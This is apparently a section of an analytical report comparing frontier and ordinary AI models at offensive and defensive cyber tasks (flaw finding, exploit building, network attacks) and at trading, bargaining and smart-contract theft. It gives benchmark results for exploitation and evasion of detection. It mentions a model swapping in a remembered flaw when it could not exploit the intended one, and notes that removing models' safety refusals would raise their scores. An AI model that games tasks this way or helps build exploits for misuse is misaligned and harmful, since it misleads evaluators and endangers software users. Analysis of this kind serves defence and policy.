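Spotting a flaw may take little ability once someone has picked out the right piece of code. In April, Fort tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by isolating the function that contained a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had used as a showcase. He gave eight small or cheap models the function and some background, but no tools, and asked each to assess it. All eight spotted the flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

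The same eight models had mixed results on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which takes careful arithmetic to see. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recovered the full chain of reasoning and Kimi K2 recovered part of it, while the other six missed essential parts. One of the six, Qwen3 32B, had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly but declared the OpenBSD code robust. Fort calls this pattern "jagged" because a model's rank on one task does little to predict its rank on the next.

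The main objection was that Fort had isolated the code. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* said this changes the task from finding a needle in a haystack to telling a needle from a single straw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the models received hints about what to look for. Fort had already acknowledged both points and called his results an upper bound on what these models would do in a fully autonomous scan. He argued that any well-designed system, including Anthropic's, narrows the search before a model examines the code closely.

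The nano-analyzer tests answer part of the objection. Fort ran the tool on the whole 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, three times with each of six models. The models found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs, and GPT-OSS-120b found it in all three of its runs. Fort argues that a scan of the whole kernel would have given the same result, because the tool treats each file separately. Even then, the flaw would have been one of hundreds of suspected flaws, and it might not have ranked among the 30 or 40 that people looked at.

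Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, examined whether Mythos Preview leads older models in finding real-world security flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. This rise is weaker evidence for Mythos Preview than it looks, because spending on the search also jumped when Anthropic promised its partners up to $100 million of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

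The experience of curl, a program for transferring data, supports that suspicion. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the earlier tools. But this was a hard test because earlier scans had already removed the easier flaws, and one project isn't enough to answer the question.

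Mythos Preview also found flaws in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Carlini and colleagues report that it discovered a 16-year-old flaw that automatic tests and human reviewers had all missed. The flaw wasn't critical, and Anthropic thought it would be hard to exploit. In several hundred runs costing roughly $10,000, the model found several other important flaws. Version 8.1 of FFmpeg fixed three of the flaws.

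The flaw went undiscovered for sixteen years, but that doesn't prove an ordinary model would also have missed it, and Anthropic reported no test of an older model on the same code with the same budget. Still, the case is a reason not to conclude from AISLE's tests that finding flaws is always easy. The gap between models probably depends on how subtle the flaw is and how many capable people have already looked for it.

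### Rejecting false alarms

A scanner that flags all code as unsafe would find every flaw and still be useless. After Fort published his first results, a reader gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs.

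Better software around the models reduced this problem, but the models then missed the real flaw more often. Three of the six models took part in the later nano-analyzer test, which added the repeated reviews. Their false alarms on the repaired code fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, and their detections of the real flaw fell from nine in nine to six in nine. Part of the drop in detections may come from giving them the whole file instead of one function.

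Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large program. Across all six models in the later test, one run in 18 raised a false alarm on the repaired file. At that rate, a scan of 35,000 sound files would raise about 1,900 false alarms. The real scan left only hundreds of suspected flaws, presumably because most files look less suspicious than one with a recent repair. If a person has to check every alarm, a model that raises fewer false ones is worth paying for.

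Mythos Preview seems to have been good at judging the flaws it found. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports for Anthropic and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. But Anthropic had filtered the reports before the reviewers saw them, and published no matching figure for an older model. Cloudflare, which had early access, also noticed that the model raised few false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this to the model's ability to build exploits, which it can use to prove that a flaw is real. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

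An automatic check can remove much of this advantage. Programmers have tools that detect memory errors as a program runs, and when Anthropic used one with Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model before Mythos Preview, all 112 flaws that it reported to the makers of the Firefox browser turned out to be real. A better model should help more with errors of logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. Such a tool would not detect that error, so somebody has to understand what the page was for in order to find it.

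Larger models don't always have better judgement, though. Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short piece of code that looks unsafe but isn't, and several small open-weight models got it right while most of the large commercial ones got it wrong. Most of those results date from 2025, and Opus 4.6 now passes the test.

### Repairing it

There is much less evidence on repairing flaws. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks, and only one focuses on defence, specifically on writing rules to detect attacks. In answer to a single question, GPT-OSS-120b proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD adopted. OpenAI had its frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, write patches for flaws it had found. Neither case compares models on the same repairs.

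Many memory errors can be fixed by adding a missing check, which ordinary models can probably do as well as more capable ones. Repairing a complicated program without changing what it does for its users may be harder. People also limit the pace of repair. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found, partly because human reviewers check each report before maintainers receive it.

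### Building an exploit

When maintainers publish a repair, they reveal where the flaw was, so attackers don't always have to find it themselves. Everyone who hasn't installed the repair remains exposed. Carlini and colleagues say that a large share of real harm comes from flaws that already have a published repair. The attacker's main task is then to build an exploit before people update their software, and the gap between models at this task has been very large.

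The best-known comparison uses flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that when Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. These are counts of attempts rather than separate flaws, so a few easy flaws could account for many of the 181. Anthropic ran the test without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised page, so these exploits alone could not have taken over an ordinary copy of Firefox.

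Anthropic also tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated software-testing programme. It grades the worst crash a model causes on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of what the program does next. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets. It therefore caused perhaps two or three times as many simple crashes as the older models, which never achieved complete control.

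These are Anthropic's own tests, but two academic benchmarks from May 2026 found the same pattern. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with its normal defences on. Each model received the flawed code and the repair, and had 300 turns to get as far as it could. The benchmark divides the work into 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. A program checks each capability, so nobody has to judge whether a model succeeded.

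The eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes, but in the main test none of them got as far as running its own code. GPT-5.5 did so once, when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's scaffold instead of the standard one. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws with the standard scaffold. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the same benchmark, gives 21 because it adds runs in which the test software encouraged the model to use up its turns. The type of flaw greatly affected the public models' results but hardly affected Mythos Preview's.

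The other benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, testing seven models on 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. A model had two hours and one attempt per flaw, with standard defences off, and succeeded if it used that flaw to run unauthorised code. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. The last column below applies the formula for expected cost per success to their cost estimates.

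| Model | Successes with the intended flaw | Successes with any flaw | Successes with defences on | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 | not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 | $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 | $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 | $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 | $670 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | $440 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 | $1,430 |

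An attempt with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, cost less than a fifth as much as one with GPT-5.5, but each success cost more than five times as much. With the defences on, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from 1.3-fold to about twofold, and five of the seven models had three successes or fewer. An attacker facing ordinary, up-to-date defences would have got almost nothing from those five, at least with one attempt per flaw.

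Wang and colleagues ran two models for six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6, the weakerai model, stopped making progress after about half an hour, with roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. We would expect this if the older model lacked reach, in the AISI study's sense, and not just speed.

Several things distort the scores in the table. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, so their scores understate what they could do for someone who removed those refusals. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow the required kind of exploit, so Mythos Preview solved about 27 per cent of the solvable tasks.

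Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials itself. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, whereas Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts. An instruction file seems unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's tenfold lead over Opus 4.6, but it could explain some of the smaller lead over GPT-5.5.

No single model was best at everything, either. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel and Mythos Preview exploited 12, while no other model exploited more than one. All the runs together, including the six-hour ones, solved 239 tasks, so someone with access to several models could do noticeably better than someone with only the best one.

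### How long one model stayed ahead

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of that trend. Some early comparisons showed the two models as equal, partly because testers had used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum.

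By September several models had scored higher on ExploitGym than Mythos Preview, which solved 157 tasks, or 17 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's new model, reports 42 per cent for Astra, about 30 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 22 for Claude Opus 5. These figures aren't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's, because OpenAI limited tokens instead of time and used a revised set of 869 tasks. Special versions of a model can also score much higher than the original. GPT-5.5 solved 13 per cent of the tasks in the original study, while CyberMaterial, a security newsletter, reports 26 per cent for a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber and 39.5 per cent for its successor.

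Astra got the maximum score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the score overstated its ability because the model might have learned about old flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw in the task, remembered a different published flaw and used that instead. The company therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

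OpenAI's results allow a comparison of the same two models on several kinds of work, all without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for 41 older flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
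| ExploitBench, new version | Build exploits for 20 recent flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws, nearly all unknown, in 22 targets | 45.5% | 4.5% |

Sol and Astra were close at finding flaws when the source code was available, though both may have remembered some of the 183 flaws in that test. Astra was far better at exploiting new flaws that neither model could have remembered. On the original ExploitBench, it would have looked only moderately better. Its sevenfold lead on the new flaws is hard to dismiss, even though 20 flaws is a small sample and the scores for old and new flaws may not be on quite the same scale, because the main ExploitBench score gives credit for partial progress. Retrying didn't close the gap on SRE-Bench, where Sol reached 68.7 per cent with four attempts and Astra 99.2.

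So the advantage passed from one model to another within about five months, but a newer frontier model again had a large lead over the one before it. This suggests that using the best available model continues to help with building exploits, even if no model stays best for long.

Outside testers found a large but less extreme lead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test on real software and devices, with no planted flaws, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The lead was larger on the easy tasks, where Astra solved 63 per cent and Sol 14 per cent, than on the hard ones, where Astra solved 39 per cent and Sol 17 per cent. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks.

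Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did when they had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They gave it up to 64 helper agents and no expert advice. Astra built a working exploit for the browser in 29 hours, needed another 12 to adapt it to the official release, and broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. The two results may differ because of the targets or because OpenAI gave the model more resources. They don't show whether an older model with the same resources would have failed.

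### Running a whole attack

Attackers usually need more than one exploit. They also have to find their way around a network, steal passwords, move between machines and recover when something goes wrong. AISI tests these skills in simulated networks called ranges. As noted earlier, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, so by then the ability was no longer limited to one developer's models.

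Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the version of the model AISI tested in April failed there, although it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial ones. In May, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Epoch AI notes that no other model had completed it.

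Ordinary models are further behind on such attacks than their results on short tasks might suggest. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks. But Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones in AISI's April test and almost never built a working Firefox exploit. AISI warned that its finding didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps.

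Irregular's CyScenarioBench covers ten long attack scenarios, and several developers have published comparable scores for it.

| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 37% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |

A modest difference in reliability at each step could explain much of this spread. If an attack had ten equally hard steps and no way to recover from errors, overall success rates of 59 and 27 per cent would correspond to success rates of 95 and 88 per cent on each step.

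These tests leave out most of what a defender does. AISI's early ranges had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside.

On Irregular's shorter tasks, Astra averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. On evading detection, it scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. Neither test shows how Astra's lead would change on a well-guarded network. It could be smaller than on an unguarded range if avoiding detection is what limits attacks there, or larger because a model that needs fewer attempts leaves fewer traces.

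### The model or the system around it

Fort argues more broadly that the lasting advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model", meaning the software that directs the search, checks the findings and produces reports that maintainers trust. He lists four things that determine results: the model's intelligence, its speed, the number of tokens a dollar buys, and the security knowledge built into the surrounding system. He says a thousand adequate detectives can turn up more flaws by covering all of the code than a single brilliant one can by picking the likeliest places.

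AISLE's record gives this some support. Outside bodies have recognised more than 180 of its discoveries, including all 12 flaws that OpenSSL fixed in one security release. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that AISLE and Anthropic each had three published FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle, after the showcase flaws had been fixed. But AISLE used many models for its main work, including Anthropic's, so its record shows that a good system can compete without Mythos Preview, but not that small models are enough. Three flaws each are also too few for a comparison, and both companies may have found others they can't yet disclose.

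For exploits, the evidence favors the most capable models. The critics' last reply to AISLE was that its small models had produced no working exploits. Fort asked seven of them how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and their answers were often sensible, but they couldn't run code and he never tested their plans. He agrees that building exploits may depend more on frontier models. Lee and Brumley used the same system for every model in their main test, and the difference in results remained. GPT-5.5's total rose only from zero to one out of 41 when it used its own developer's scaffold, while Mythos Preview reached 18 on the standard one. Better scaffolds might narrow this gap for weaker models, but none closed it in these tests.

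Fort considers this less important because defenders mostly need to find, check and repair flaws. AISLE goes further and says defenders don't need expensive models. That may be right for much of defenders' work, though they also use exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. Exploits matter more for misuse, because an attacker can't do much with a flaw without one.

The frontier labs' evidence has its own bias, because Anthropic and OpenAI both gain from a reputation for having the most powerful models and ran many of the tests themselves. The academic benchmarks weren't fully independent either, since ExploitGym has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Still, the lead in exploits also appears in tests by rival developers, universities and security firms, while the lead in spotting flaws is weak even in some of the frontier labs' own results.

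### Which stages reward the frontier

| Stage | Frontier model's lead | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Small for flaws within one file | Cheap models can read everything |
| Spotting a flaw | Small for common flaws, possibly large for subtle ones | Many ordinary attempts can replace one good one, unless their chance of success is near zero |
| Rejecting false alarms | Moderate, and small for memory errors | Automatic tools can confirm some flaws but not others |
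| Repairing it | Unknown | Nobody has compared models properly, and human review takes time |
| Building an exploit | Very large, especially with defences on | Many steps depend on each other, and weaker models stop making progress |
| Running a whole attack | Large on undefended networks, uncertain on defended ones | Errors add up over a long chain, but evasion has hardly improved |

An attacker can use different models for different steps. They could find a flaw by scanning a program with a free model or waiting for a published patch, then use a frontier model only to build the exploit.

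## Does trading reward the most capable model?

A trader's forecast earns money only if it is better than the forecast the price already reflects. If everyone can see that a $100 share is worth $103, it won't cost $100 for long. In theory, trading should therefore reward the best model more than almost any other work does, as long as rivals don't have the same model. Public tests of AI traders haven't found this, but they are poorly suited to detecting it, and most left out the strongest models.

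### Why a small lead should pay

All investors together own the whole market, so before costs their average return is the market's return. If the market rises 8 per cent and investors with half the money earn 10 per cent, the rest must earn 6 per cent. Profit above the market's return therefore comes out of other people's returns. Some of those people don't mind much, because they are selling to pay for a house or to reduce a risk.

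The clearest measurements of the value of a small lead come from high-frequency trading, in which computers trade within fractions of a second. When news changes the value of a share, offers to trade at the old price stay open for a moment. The first firm to accept one takes the profit, and the others get nothing. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studied these races using London Stock Exchange message records, which include the failed attempts that ordinary trading data leave out.

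Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had a race about once a minute. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading volume. The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. But Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

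So a lead of a few millionths of a second can decide who profits. But six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of both the wins and the losses, so even the leaders often lost. These races also reward speed, so a language model that takes seconds to answer can't compete in them, though it might help engineers write faster software. In slower contests, such as judging a company's prospects from its accounts, several traders can profit before the price adjusts, and luck matters much more.

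### Why the edge disappears

A profitable trade pushes the price towards the value the trader has spotted. As more people learn the same strategy, they buy earlier and leave less profit for one another, until what remains no longer covers the cost of trading. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published signals that had predicted share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26 per cent lower after the original data ended but before publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. The first drop may mean some of the original results were partly luck. The further drop is what one would expect if investors read the papers and copied the strategies.

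The same should happen to an edge that comes from an AI model. If every fund can rent the same model, prices soon reflect its forecasts and no fund gains much over the others. A fund that had the model three months before its rivals could do well during those months.

### Separating skill from exposure

Researchers often judge AI traders by their returns, but a return mixes skill with the risks that the trader happened to take. Finance separates the two like this:

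return above cash = alpha + beta × (market's return above cash) + other exposures + chance

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio can also have other exposures, which are bets on broad groups of shares, such as small or fast-growing companies. Alpha is the average return that none of these exposures explains, and it is the usual measure of skill. Suppose the market earns 12 per cent more than cash. Someone who puts half their money in a fund that tracks the market and keeps the rest in cash has a beta of 0.5, and earns 6 per cent more than cash without any skill. If an AI trader with the same beta and no other exposures earns 8 per cent more than cash, its alpha is 2 per cent.

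*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied this method to six models in a test called rta-bench-1. The test replays three periods of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the decline of 2022, and the rise from January to November 2026. An agent starts with $100,000 and can trade 56 large companies after every fifth trading day. The test shows it only headlines published before each decision.

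None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3 per cent a year, with a plausible range from −4.7 to 0.1. In 2022 all six models lost less on average than the market, which fell 18.6 per cent, but they did so by keeping much of their money in cash. Wang also swapped the stock in each trade for a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with the 50th for a trader with no skill.

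The table shows the average alpha, in per cent a year, from the runs in which Wang hid company names and dates.

| Model | Runs per period | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | +7.7 | +2.7 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | −9.2 | −8.9 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | −8.4 | −3.0 | +3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | −2.3 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | −2.6 | 0.0 | −3.2 |
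| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | +3.6 | −0.5 | +1.8 |

Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny open-weight model, came first in two periods and last in the third. It usually bought one stock and held it, so its results are probably luck. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

These results are good evidence against the idea that any chatbot with a news feed can beat the market, but weak evidence about frontier models, because Wang tested only small and mid-size ones. The agents also could not search the web or run code, and they used only prices and headlines that every other trader could see. A frontier model that can write and test its own forecasting software might do better.

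### Why better tests are hard to build

Luck makes even a valuable trading edge hard to detect. In rta-bench-1, a single run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 per cent a year, so an alpha would have had to be at least roughly 14 per cent to be statistically significant. A true edge of 3 per cent would be worth $30 million a year to a fund managing $1 billion, but with this much noise it would take about 23 years of trading to detect. Telling apart two agents whose true alphas differ by 3 percentage points would take about twice as long, if their luck were independent.

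Replaying past decades doesn't solve the problem, because models may have memorized what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. The model didn't seem to benefit from this memory in the trading test. Still, a frontier model that has memorized more could get better results in a replay without being better at trading.

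Small timing errors in a test can also make a trading rule look profitable when it isn't. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule gained 0.32 per cent per trade, partly because it used the closing price to trade on news from later that evening. When the test allowed trades only after the news came out, the rule lost 0.07 per cent per trade.

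Live trading avoids both problems, but a trading day can't be repeated. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models on live prices for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. The models traded US shares and also bet on events through Polymarket, a prediction market. A model's score on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, had almost no correlation with its return on shares (0.054) and a negative correlation with its return on Polymarket (−0.38).

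All 21 models made money on shares, between 1.8 and 6.3 per cent, but only four made money on Polymarket. Yu and colleagues included leading models of the time, such as GPT-5, so their study is more direct evidence about capability than Wang's. But the evidence is still weak, because with 21 models a correlation of −0.38 could easily be chance, LMArena doesn't measure skill at finance, and the researchers didn't separate alpha from exposure.

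One study did find a large alpha. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a leading American model, which they don't name, search the web and rate about 1,000 large US companies each night from April 2025 to January 2026. They calculated the return from buying the 20 top-rated shares at the next morning's opening price and holding them for a day. These portfolios gained about 50 per cent over the period, compared with 26 per cent for the index. The model couldn't pick losers, since its lowest-rated shares did about as well as expected from their exposures.

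Chen and Pu report an alpha of 0.184 per cent a day in their text, or about 46 per cent a year, but 0.334 per cent a day in their results table. Either figure would be extraordinary for large companies that thousands of professionals follow. The model made its predictions before the outcomes occurred, so it couldn't have remembered them. But 158 trading days in a mostly rising market is a short record, and the strategy replaced more than half of its shares every day, so its returns depend on low trading costs.

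If the edge is real, it may come from the web search, the daily trading or the model itself. Chen and Pu always used the latest version of one model, so they can't separate these explanations, and the study gives no estimate of what an ordinary model would have earned. A proper test would run a frontier model and an ordinary one in the same software, on the same live days, with many runs of each. Even then, detecting a modest difference might take years.

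### What trading firms do

Trading firms probably know more about this than academics do, but they have good reason to keep profitable methods secret, so published evidence may understate what the best models can earn. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a study by Sheng and colleagues in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 per cent a year higher than those that didn't. Because the study compared adopters with funds that had no generative AI, it doesn't show whether a better model earns more than an ordinary one. The adopters may also have been better run to begin with.

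Ordinary investors are starting to use AI traders too. Robinhood, a large American trading app, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts. Wang recommends that people use such agents to carry out a strategy they already have reason to trust. In the tests, the models followed instructions much better than they picked shares. For example, a rule to keep 30 per cent in cash when the market looked risky cut GPT-5.6 Luna's shareholdings by about 30 percentage points. An ordinary model can probably carry out this kind of strategy well enough.

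### When AI traders face each other

Laboratory markets can show more clearly whether traders profit from being more capable than their rivals, because the experimenter knows what each contract is worth. Galanis gave groups of three AI traders private clues about a contract that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. In the easiest setting, each trader saw one of three clues, and the answer was yes if at least two were positive. A first trader with a positive clue should put the chance of yes at 75 per cent and push the price to 0.75. A second trader with a positive clue can infer from that price that the first trader's clue was also positive, and push the price to 1.

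Galanis ran 1,772 such markets in January 2026 with eight small or older models. A trader's profit rose by about £14 in play money for each extra point its model scored on a general index of AI capability, and fell by about £11 for each extra point in the group's average score. On these figures, a trader whose model improved by ten points while its two rivals' models stayed the same would gain about £104, and each rival would lose about £37. If all three models improved by ten points, each trader would gain only about £31. They would still gain because the experiment's automatic market maker in effect paid traders for making the price more accurate, which a stock exchange doesn't do.

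Only Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the eight models, made money on average. This fits the theory well, but capability, trading position and the other conditions together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in profits.

In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the three easier settings, they reached the right price more often than the January models. In the hardest setting, which takes several rounds of reasoning about what others know, they reached it in 17 per cent of markets, compared with 19 per cent for the January models. But they were confidently wrong in only 10 per cent, down from 30, and usually left the price near 0.5. A trader who avoids big mistakes loses less money, so a better model might have a financial advantage even in this setting. Galanis didn't have the April models trade against the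 January ones, which would have measured how much money the stronger models could win from the weaker.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did pit unequal models against each other in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where AI buyers and sellers negotiated over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, bargaining with itself. Prices were 9.5 per cent lower on average when a weaker model replaced it as the seller (14 per cent lower with GPT-3.5), and 1 to 2 per cent higher when a weaker model replaced it as the buyer. On a $400,000 home, 2 per cent is $8,000, far more than any difference in what the models cost to run.

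OpenAI's o3 was the best at holding prices up as a seller and among the best at getting discounts as a buyer, but it closed too few deals to earn the most. GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit as a seller, 13 times as much as GPT-3.5. Some of the weaker models' losses also came from simple mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, while the small GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.4 per cent. This part of the gap disappears once a model stops making such mistakes. Zhu and colleagues show that unequal bargaining power can matter, but all of these models are old, so the study doesn't show how much today's frontier models would gain over today's ordinary ones.

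Forecasting contests test a closely related skill. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that in another Metaculus comparison, on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters outscored the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

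AI systems have therefore caught up quickly with skilled people at estimating the chances of events, but that alone doesn't make them profitable traders. If an event has a 70 per cent chance and a contract that pays $1 if it happens already costs 70 cents, a trader who knows the exact chance still can't expect to profit. The contests also compare people with bots, and a bot's result depends on the software around its model as well as the model itself.

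### Unfair advantage

If more capable models do earn more in trading, the resulting harm could be an unfair advantage, crime or a less stable market. Only crime counts as misuse, and measures against misuse would do little about the other two.

A fund that beats its rivals with a model they can't get has normally broken no law, and neither has a car dealer who uses a frontier model to bargain with a customer's free one. Refusals and account monitoring don't help, because nobody is using the model for a forbidden purpose. Wider access would help, as would rules that make a small lead matter less. Where traders race to act first, an exchange could collect orders over a short interval and process them together, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier brings no reward. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that market designs that eliminate these races would reduce the cost of being able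 to buy or sell immediately, as they measure it, by 17 per cent.

Restricting a frontier model to a few trusted companies can make this problem worse, because any of them that trade get an advantage their rivals can't buy. The restriction may still be worthwhile to keep a dangerous ability from criminals.

### Theft and manipulation

The link between capability and stolen money is most direct in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds automatically. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one may be able to take the money at once, so researchers can value an exploit in dollars. Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025) introduced SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models attacked simulated copies of these contracts and together exploited 207 of them, taking $550 million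 in simulated funds.

The models' training data might have described the older attacks, so Anthropic looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after 1 March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the ten models, exploited half of them and took a simulated $4.5 million. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited one of the contracts, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus 4.5 took more because it also searched for other places with the same flaw. A benchmark that counts only successes would score the two models equally on this contract.

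That contract also seems to account for most of Opus 4.5's total, so the dollar figures depend heavily on a few contracts with large takings. Anthropic estimated that simulated takings on the recent contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but a trend based on so few contracts could easily change.

Attacking contracts with no known flaws was much less profitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each searched 2,849 recently launched contracts and found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, so a thief would barely have broken even. These models are now a year old, and newer ones are much better at building exploits, so the same search might be more profitable today. Being first also matters, because the first attacker empties the contract and leaves nothing for the second. For this kind of harm, it makes sense to put safeguards on the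 model and to have a frontier model check a contract before anyone puts money into it.

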